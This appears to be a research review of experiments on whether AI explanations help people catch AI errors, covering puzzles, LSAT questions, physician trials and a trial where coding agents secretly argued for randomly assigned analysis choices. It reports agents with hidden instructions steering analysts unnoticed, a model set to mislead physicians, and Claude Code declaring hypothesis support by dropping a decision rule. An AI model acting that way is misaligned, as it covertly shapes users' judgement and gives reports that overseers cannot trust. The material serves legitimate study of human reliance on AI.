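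Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes for which the student rejected its answer and found the right one. Each group faced 80 mistakes in all. Students with rationales recovered from 13 of them (16.2 per cent), and students with probabilities recovered from 30 (37.5 per cent). The second figure is not the rate for bare recommendations, because the probabilities gave students extra information and could also point them to the AI's second choice.

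A test across all four kinds of support narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055), although the gap looks large. If the four were equally good, differences this big would turn up about one time in 18, and the usual threshold is one in 20. The two groups also saw answers from different models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the rationales and accompanying answers, while a network built for such puzzles supplied the probabilities and its own answers. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in the mistakes the two models made.

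The first version of the paper emphasised this result more. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) compares the two versions. The first was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and its abstract included the claim that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". On 18 August 2026 the researchers replaced it with a revision that no longer used the word "persuasion". They kept the two recovery rates but added the p-value, which showed that the differences were not significant, and concluded in the new abstract that no kind of support works best everywhere.

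Results from the second kind of problem support that conclusion. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, that involve analysing a short written argument. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and again six were right and four were wrong.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
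|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Rationale by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students given ChatGPT-5's rationales accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than students without them. They were the only group to score above the AI's own 60 per cent, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

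This is the best result for rationales among the three 2026 studies, but each group had only 20 students, and no students worked without AI. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Follow-up tests support the difference in accuracy, but the evidence for the difference in recovery is less clear.

Other LSAT experiments have been less encouraging. Marusich and colleagues cite one by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in which people did better with a language model's answers than without them but still scored 4 per cent lower than the model alone. Bansal and colleagues, from whom Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations, had earlier found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice but did not improve the human-AI team's performance.

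### Earlier experiments taken together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations fell short on decisions and did better at creating content. They tended to beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse when the AI alone outperformed people. Adding explanations to the AI's output made no significant difference to how the combinations performed.

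That benchmark is demanding. If a doctor's accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent with help from a model that scores 85, the result counts as a loss, even though the doctor's patients are better off. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues measured the effect of explanations more directly, by comparing predictions that came with explanations to predictions alone. According to Marusich and colleagues, it found that explanations based on features or rules often brought no improvement.

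Most of those experiments came before language models could argue fluently for any answer. The newer studies suggest that fluent explanations have not solved the problem and have sometimes made people worse at catching errors. But explanations can help in some tasks even if their average effect is zero. Besides the LSAT result, Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

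### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best-supported account is that explanations help when they make it easier for a person to check whether an answer is right. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) suggests instead that people accept bad advice despite explanations because they mostly make decisions by mental shortcuts. On that view, the remedy is to make people think, for example by having them answer before they see the AI's answer.

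*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people decide whether checking an AI's advice is worth the effort. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy, because people could solve it themselves without much effort. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money. These effects of effort and reward would not be expected if people relied on the AI only out of habit.

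A simple calculation shows how the choice works. Let q be the probability that the advice is wrong, d the probability that a check would reveal the error, and L the loss from acting on wrong advice. Checking is worth its cost c if

$$c < q \times d \times L.$$

Suppose the advice is wrong one time in five, a check would reveal three-quarters of the errors, and acting on bad advice would waste 100 minutes. A check then saves an average of 15 minutes (0.2 × 0.75 × 100), before counting the time it takes. If it takes 40 minutes, a sensible person will accept the advice without checking and sometimes be wrong. If an explanation cuts the check to 5 minutes, checking becomes worthwhile.

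But an explanation can also change how likely the reader thinks an error is. Suppose it is so convincing that the reader puts q at 0.04, although the model's error rate is still 0.2. Checking now seems worth only 3 minutes, so the reader skips even the 5-minute check. The explanation has made checking easier but the reader less willing to check. Whether it helps on balance depends on which effect is larger, which could explain why the experiments disagree.

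### One answer that is easy to check and one that is not

If a model reports that 8,633 is not a prime number, a person could check by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but would have to try 24 primes to find a factor. If the model adds that 8,633 is 89 times 97, the person can confirm the answer with a single multiplication. A false explanation would fail the same check, however well it was written.

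In an invented example, a team enters the MIT Solve competition with a phone app that helps village health workers detect anaemia from a photograph of the inner eyelid. The model recommends failing the entry and gives the rationale that the team understands too little about the communities it wants to serve. The screener can reread the application and confirm that it contains little about those communities. But finding out whether the team really lacks this understanding, and whether the project would fail because of it, would require interviews or a trial in a few villages, which is at least as much work as evaluating the project without the rationale. The model could also have written an equally fluent rationale for passing the entry, praising the team's focus on a cheap and simple tool.

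This fits what Lane and colleagues found for the two kinds of criteria. Rationales had no significant effect on how often screeners followed objections about facts, which they could check in the application on their own. Rationales had a clear effect on how often screeners followed objections that called for judgement, where there was little to check. The researchers suggest giving screeners reasons both for and against an application. This would show them that the model can argue for both sides, though it would not make either argument easier to check.

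A long explanation does not help if checking it takes as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the summary by reading the passage or by studying the explanation. Vasconcelos pointed out that both were equally hard, so it was not surprising that people accepted the AI's decision.

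LSAT questions are more like the prime number example, because the passage contains everything the reader needs to check the rationale. Suppose a passage concludes that advertising raised a shop's sales, and the rationale for an answer is that the shop also cut its prices that month. The reader then knows to check whether the passage mentions the price cut.

This account explains the visual puzzles less well. They also contain everything the solver needs, and a claim such as "each row has one more triangle" is easy to test. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal explanation back into shapes takes extra effort. But they also changed the model, the explanations and the kind of problem between the two studies, so they can't tell which change caused the different result. The explanations may have been worse, since Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some of the puzzles.

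### Sources and contradictions

In an experiment with 308 participants, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Both results fit the account based on the effort of verification. Readers who are given a source can check a claim without having to search for where to look. Spotting a contradiction takes even less effort because readers don't have to leave the text. If a rationale contains the claim that a compound has no charge and later an explanation of why it dissolves that depends on its charge, a chemist knows that something is wrong before looking anything up.

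The 208 crowdworkers in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also preferred material they could check. They had to decide whether factual claims were true, and they named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they also had explanations. This preference doesn't show that the evidence made them more accurate. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that sources, like explanations, can make people less willing to ask the model follow-up questions.

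Looking for contradictions in an explanation catches only careless errors, because a model can describe a false mechanism consistently. Reading the cited source is a better safeguard, and for a factual question this may take a minute. For a new hypothesis, the cited papers can support each step of the argument even though nobody has tested the conclusion. The scientist can check the steps with little effort, but still needs an experiment to find out whether the hypothesis is true.

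## Trials with physicians

A physician making a diagnosis reasons from incomplete evidence to a hidden cause, as a scientist often does. Several diseases could explain a patient's breathlessness, and the physician has to decide which fits best and which test would settle it. Medical cases also suit experiments because many have agreed answers, so researchers can count how often physicians follow wrong advice. Lane and colleagues, by contrast, could only compare their screeners with a panel.

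But the right diagnosis is nearly always a known disease, while a scientist may be looking for a cause that nobody has thought of. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) point out in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that most physicians also learn to work within tested guidelines and to challenge them only for a strong reason. They suggest that physicians with research training might be more willing to test a model's advice against what happens to patients. Scientists might be too, so trials with physicians could overstate how much scientists would defer to a model.

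### A model with a deliberate bias

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Their accuracy was 73.0 per cent on two cases without AI. They then read six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

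| Change from unaided accuracy | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Adding explanations to the biased model reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may not have helped at all. Even a reduction of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the harm.

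In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it conveys. Boge and Mosig raised the same difficulty about heatmaps.

### Labels that the patients' recoveries contradicted

Experts might still correct a bad model if they could see how its advice turned out. Vinas and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 223 self-described physicians recruited through an online survey platform. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

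The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
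| Effective drug: judged effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

When physicians followed the AI's labels, the results made the labels look correct. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates Vinas and colleagues had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would think the AI had been correct. To find the mistake, physicians had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. In the second experiment, physicians had to pay attention to the patients who recovered without the drug to discover that it was useless.

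A chemist who tests only the compounds a model recommends could make the same mistake. Every success would be a compound the model had recommended, and the chemist would never learn how many of the rejected ones would have worked. Testing some of the rejected compounds as well would solve this problem.

Vinas and colleagues gave no explanations for the labels, so their experiments show how a bare recommendation can distort learning. An explanation that attributed high sensitivity to a particular gene, for example, might have given physicians something to check or made them believe the label more firmly. The study also had no group that worked without labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable at first, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease or how well the system had been tested. That justifies the physicians' early treatment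 decisions better than their final judgements, which came after 60 outcomes.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found that expertise did not clearly protect 225 physicians from the advice of a model set to mislead them.

### Annotations on brain scans

Visual explanations had a better result in a study of intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 people from ten countries read 50 head CT scans along with patient information. Everyone read every case in three separate sessions, held in random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Because each reader worked under all three conditions, differences in skill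 between groups could not explain the result.

*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the study, and Yesil (2026) gives the main figures in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. Fifty of the readers were radiologists, and the other 75 were physicians from other fields or trainees. The AI was right in 80 per cent of cases. When its advice was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who would otherwise be right in 80 per cent of such cases would then be right in about 88 per cent.

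This figure includes the benefit of the prediction. The annotations reduced underreliance, which is better evidence that the annotations themselves helped. That comparison must be with predictions alone, because readers can reject advice only if they receive some. Gaube and colleagues found the improvement mainly in difficult cases where the patient did have a haemorrhage.

They also found that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. Readers may therefore have gained simply by following the AI more often. The odds ratio covers only cases with correct advice, so it can't show whether annotations made readers better or worse at catching the wrong advice in the other 20 per cent of cases.

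Annotations did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Readers with correct annotated advice were 1.81 seconds faster per scan than readers without AI (p = 0.071). Yesil attributes the lack of a significant saving to the effort of checking the marked features. An annotation can make checking easier by showing radiologists where to look, but they still have to examine those features themselves.

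### Heatmaps and comparison images

Other visual explanations have added little to the benefit of AI predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent without AI to 87.7 per cent with its predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further increase was not significant.

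In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations based on typical example images reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The explanations also made the sonographers more confident. Some sonographers did worse with the explanations, so a small average gain can hide harm to individual experts' performance.

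### Written reasons for a diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, with help from a model that was right about 79 per cent of the time. Each physician saw the model's predictions with one of four additions: only the model's confidence, a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale from OpenAI's GPT-4V.

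Without help, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. Predictions without an explanation raised this the most, by about 26 percentage points, and predictions with rationales raised it the least, by about 18. The 8-point difference was not significant, so adding rationales may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that it improved accuracy.

Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that experts resist bad advice. But the physicians were rarely right to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another from the model would have shown no decline. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task supports the claim better, because the students relied more on the AI than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

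A parallel experiment had 623 members of the public judge whether a mark on the skin was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Their accuracy started higher, so it could fall further, and rationales increased both the benefit of correct predictions and the harm of wrong ones. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 13.4 points with a rationale and 8.6 without an explanation, while wrong predictions lowered it by 21.1 and 14.6 points. In one case, the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the rationale was that its two halves did not match. A reader could confirm the mismatch from the photograph, but would need medical training to know that a harmless mole can look like that.

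Rationales may have helped the physicians judge how much to trust their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI, though some of that improvement may have come from the AI's predictions. Timing also mattered. When physicians saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only on cases the AI got right was 19 points higher with rationales, the largest increase for any of the four forms. This estimate is rough because each combination of form and order had only about 19 physicians.

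In a 2026 experiment, radiologists made more accurate diagnoses when GPT-4 explained its advice step by step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who received a step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a short answer.

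Part of the 7.2 points probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its steps (80 per cent of cases) than when it gave a short answer (75 per cent). Radiologists followed about nine in ten of its correct diagnoses, so the extra five correct cases in 100 could account for up to about 4.5 points. The advantage of rationales remained significant when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI's diagnoses and explanations were correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, although this also removed cases where the advice could make the most difference.

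Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses 30.4 per cent of the time when it gave step-by-step rationales. When it gave short answers, which often contained a brief explanation, they did so 30.6 per cent of the time if that explanation was also wrong and 25.0 per cent if it was right. Spitzer and colleagues think the rationales helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes, but these figures don't show that they helped more than short answers did. The third kind of advice, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, did much worse than the rationales. Radiologists given the list followed the model's first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. The list may have looked complete, which would discourage radiologists from considering other diagnoses.

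### Evidence about the patient and evidence about the model

The trials somewhat support the idea that explanations work better when they point to evidence a physician can check. The brain-scan annotations directed readers to places on the scan. GPT-4's step-by-step rationales were supposed to describe its reasoning, but they also drew attention to facts about the patient. For a woman with cancer that had spread from her eye, the rationale cited a mass in the eye socket, masses in the liver and years of blindness in that eye. A radiologist could check each of these against the case description without knowing how GPT-4 had reached its diagnosis.

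A heatmap can accurately show what a model relied on and still direct a physician to the wrong part of a scan. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that correctly identified a scan with a brain tumour but relied on the patient's eyeball. An auditor would learn from such a heatmap that the model was unreliable, but a physician diagnosing the patient would learn nothing about the tumour and might reject a correct answer.

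An explanation can also describe the model and point to evidence in the patient. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) presents a model that looks for features dermatologists use and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanations name those features and outline them on the image. The researchers tested it with 116 clinicians, who worked first without AI, then with its diagnoses, and then with both diagnoses and explanations. The explanations increased the clinicians' trust and confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later eye-tracking study, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues also reported better diagnoses.

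But easily found evidence is useful only to someone who can interpret it. Radiologists know what blood looks like on a CT scan, while the people judging moles could see the asymmetry and still draw the wrong conclusion. This may also be why the primary care physicians gained nothing extra from rationales about skin diseases they could rarely identify on their own. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the study's lead author as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

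In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) propose giving physicians information about the AI's reliability and relevant past cases instead of after-the-fact explanations. In the dermatology trial, however, similar cases did not outperform predictions alone. None of these trials compared checkable evidence with an account of the model's reasoning for the same advice, while also making sure that experts could interpret the evidence. The advantage of checkable evidence is therefore a reasonable inference from studies with different tasks and models, but it has not yet been shown experimentally.

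Scientists at the edge of their field may be more like the primary care physicians than the radiologists. An annotation can point to a haemorrhage because the blood is already visible on the scan, but the evidence that would settle a new hypothesis may not exist yet. Some scientific decisions, such as how to analyse a dataset, have no agreed answer, so experts may defer to a model and have no outcome they can use to check whether they should have.

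## A randomised trial of data analysts' judgement calls

When a decision has no right answer, researchers can test the influence of advice by assigning it at random and seeing whether people's decisions follow it. They can't count cases of overreliance, because no advice is wrong. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe a trial of this kind in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what a programme or treatment caused. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs code and discusses the work with its user.

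The client was a fictional farming cooperative, Greenfields, which subsidised an advisory service that its member farms could choose to join. The analysts received invented records of the farms and had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, give a confidence interval, and recommend extending the service to every farm or ending it. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), the board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent.

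Each analyst had to make four analytical decisions and then the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| How to compare farms | Compare results, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare how much results changed over time |
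| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those that enrolled |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent had a hidden instruction to make the best honest case for that option. According to the German technology site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was also instructed not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

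### Why both options are defensible

One judgement call is what to measure. Suppose a farm of 100 hectares harvests 500 tonnes a year and costs $100,000 to run. The farmer joins the service and, on its advice, buys more fertiliser. The next harvest is 530 tonnes and the costs are $105,000. Yield per hectare has risen from 5.0 to 5.3 tonnes, or 6 per cent. Yield per $1,000 spent has risen from 5.00 to 5.05 tonnes, or about 1 per cent. If every farm did the same, the service would pass the board's test on yield per hectare but fail it on yield per $1,000 spent.

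An analyst could defend yield per hectare because farmers can't easily get more land, and because a jump in fuel prices doesn't change the measure. Another could defend yield relative to money spent because farmers live on what remains after costs, and advice to buy more of everything can raise the harvest without making anyone better off. More data on the same farms would not settle which measure to use, because the two analysts would be trying to find out different things.

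The other analytical decisions are similar. For example, farms that chose to join may have been better run from the start. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of a lasting advantage like that, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if none had joined.

### What the coin flips changed

The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time across the four analytical decisions. They would have matched the agent about half the time if they had ignored it. Herdağdelen and colleagues had also registered four estimates of the agent's influence.

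| Outcome | Effect of the agent's position | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the analytical decisions | 72 points | < 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | 53 points | < 0.001 |

The figures of 86 per cent and 72 points describe the same behaviour. If 86 per cent of analysts choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 14 per cent choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the difference is 72 points.

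The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant. With about 25 analysts in each group, a difference of 17 percentage points is about four people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size. By then, the analysts could also check a recommendation against their own estimate and the board's threshold, whereas they had nothing comparable to check when choosing whether to measure by land or by money.

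The agent could still affect the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations from the agents' positions on the four analytical decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. This result needs repeating with new participants, but the invented farm example shows how it could happen. There, the choice of measure moves the estimate across the threshold, and the recommendation follows from the estimate.

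When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60 per cent of the time. This was 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed, so the rate with agreement was about 7 per cent. The estimate rests on few cases, because the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of the 200 analytical decisions. That leaves at most about 46 decisions, and the agent would have disagreed with the analyst on roughly half of them.

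Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far analysts followed the agent, though a trial of 50 people could detect only large differences. Expertise did seem to help in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an agent for a company's data-science hiring test. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left some of the test unfinished so they could break the task into parts and examine the agent's work. An expert could find invalid solutions in that test, but one who examined the farm analysis just as closely would have found no mistake in measuring yield per hectare.

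### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them suspected that someone had set the agent's positions in advance. Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

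People justifying a method normally discuss its merits and not who suggested it, so an analyst could have left out the agent while knowing that the idea was the agent's. The 15 per cent is therefore weak evidence that analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. The answers do show that readers can't tell from an analyst's reasons how much an agent contributed to a report.

An older experiment with estate agents makes it plausible that people can be influenced without realising it. According to The Transmitter, researchers gave the agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet their valuations followed those prices as closely as undergraduates' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features and their own professional judgement.

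### Faster work with fewer serious errors

The agent also seems to have made the analyses much better and faster. Ifeng reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had a serious flaw in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. It gives the median time as 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

The trial did not randomise this comparison. All 50 analysts had the agent, and the coin flips determined only what it favoured, so the unaided analyses came from other people. Those people may have been less skilled or less motivated, although a difference in skill would have to be large to explain a gap of 49 points.

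This trade-off could be worthwhile for someone commissioning one analysis. Working code matters a great deal, and the trial was designed so that neither option on any decision was a mistake. An analyst who knows little about farming might sensibly accept a competent suggestion and spend the time on something else. But analysts can get the other benefits without accepting the agent's preferences, because an agent can write correct code for whichever measure they choose.

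### Persuasion or deference

The agent gave reasons for its position in every version of the trial, so the trial can't show how much of the 86 per cent came from the arguments. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along with the agent.

An analyst persuaded by the case for yield per hectare would repeat it later, but so would one who had accepted the suggestion without much thought and then needed a justification. The repeated arguments therefore don't show whether the analysts were persuaded. It was also easy to go along with the agent, because it was writing the code and analysts could agree in one word but had to explain what to do instead if they disagreed. On 39 per cent of decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

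KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. A listing price contains no argument, yet it influenced experienced estate agents' valuations. This suggests that the AI agent's position could have had a large effect even without reasons. But rationales made the MIT Solve screeners more likely to follow GPT-4's subjective objections, and the analysts' decisions were also matters of judgement. The agent's reasons may therefore have added to the effect in this trial, but neither study shows by how much.

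A follow-up trial could separate the effect of the agent's argument from the effect of its choice. In one group, the agent would write "I'll use yield per hectare" and continue. In another, it would also give the argument for that option. A coin flip would decide which option the agent chose in both groups. If analysts followed the agent equally often, the argument would have made no difference to their choices. A third group, whose agent described both options without expressing a preference, would show what analysts chose on their own.

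### How far the result extends

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing an analysis for its results, and registering late gives less protection. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason not to rely on the borderline results.

The analysts were also new to the subject, and no real farm depended on their advice. Almost a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. An agricultural economist who had debated measures of yield for years would be more likely to start with an opinion, and could damage their reputation by choosing badly. The trial better represents scientists working with an unfamiliar kind of data, as many do with an agent's help.

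Finally, the researchers instructed the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might argue less forcefully. But when they ran an agent without assigned positions, it still favoured particular options, choosing the same five in 91 per cent of runs.

### When many teams use the same model

A shared default removes much of the variety that teams' analyses would have if each team chose by coin flip. Suppose 100 teams analyse the farm data without AI and split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions. About six teams would use each of the 16 possible combinations of choices. Now suppose that every team has an agent with the same preferences and follows it 86 per cent of the time, independently on each decision. About 55 teams would then make the four choices that the agents prefer (0.86⁴ = 0.55). A reader would naturally take agreement among 55 teams as strong support, although much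 of it came from one model. The monocultures that worry Messeri and Crockett could arise in data analysis in this way.

Social scientists who regularly use coding agents mostly use the same one. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 researchers in early 2026, in which 20 per cent used a coding agent more than once a week, and 86 per cent of those used Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that by October, 40 per cent of the researchers surveyed used coding agents regularly. Respondents to the first survey had answered an invitation to a study that offered access to Claude, so they may have been keener on it than their colleagues.

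A study of agents working alone is more reassuring about their methods. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) revisits a project in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each carry out the whole study 20 times, and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

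| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced in total | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant fall in support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significant rise in support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams' estimates. The variety of methods counts against the fear that agents will make everyone analyse data in the same way.

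Still, Claude Code rarely found that immigration increased support, while almost a fifth of the human teams' estimates showed an increase. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, but a field that relied on Claude Code would see fewer results that contradict the majority. *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, which Society Speaks (2026) summarises, similarly found that the AI systems and economists had similar typical estimates, but the economists produced more extreme ones.

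The variety in the immigration study is compatible with the fixed preferences in the farm trial. A model's default has the most influence when an analyst asks which measure to use, because the analyst wants one answer, whereas an agent that runs a whole study can try dozens of analyses.

Alizadeh and colleagues found a greater danger in how the agents drew conclusions from their estimates. When Claude Code was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared support rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while its estimates barely changed. It reached these conclusions by leaving out the decision rule, such as a requirement that four of six estimates be negative and significant. Giving the agents an anti-immigration researcher's point of view changed their methods but not their estimates or conclusions.

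A model's own beliefs may matter more than a point of view that someone assigns to it. The experiments in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents the same numbers but described them as evidence on different questions. In all three subject areas, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when it agreed with the model's existing belief and least often when it contradicted that belief. Teams that use the same model could therefore lean towards the same conclusions even if no one asked them to.

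### Asking first, arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the expert's view before giving their own, or make the strongest case for each option. They tested neither remedy, but their results give some idea of how well each might work.

Asking analysts for their view first would probably help a little. Analysts who had taken a side kept it 40 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas analysts as a whole went against the agent on only 14 per cent of decisions. But most of those who had taken a side still gave it up, and people who volunteer a view probably hold it more firmly than people who give one when asked. Language models also tend to go along with what their users seem to think, so an agent that is told the analyst's preference first might argue only for that. The analyst's choice would be more independent, but the agent would no longer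 challenge it.

Having the agent argue both sides would deal more directly with the problem in the trial, where the agent influenced analysts by "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and the analysts often didn't ask. Two arguments would at least show them that there was a choice to make. However, a model that favours one side may argue that side better or put it first, and a list of options that looks complete can mislead, as GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses misled radiologists. An analyst with two good arguments also still needs a basis for choosing between them. For the farms, the best source of one would be the cooperative's board, which could say whether its members are shorter of land or of money.

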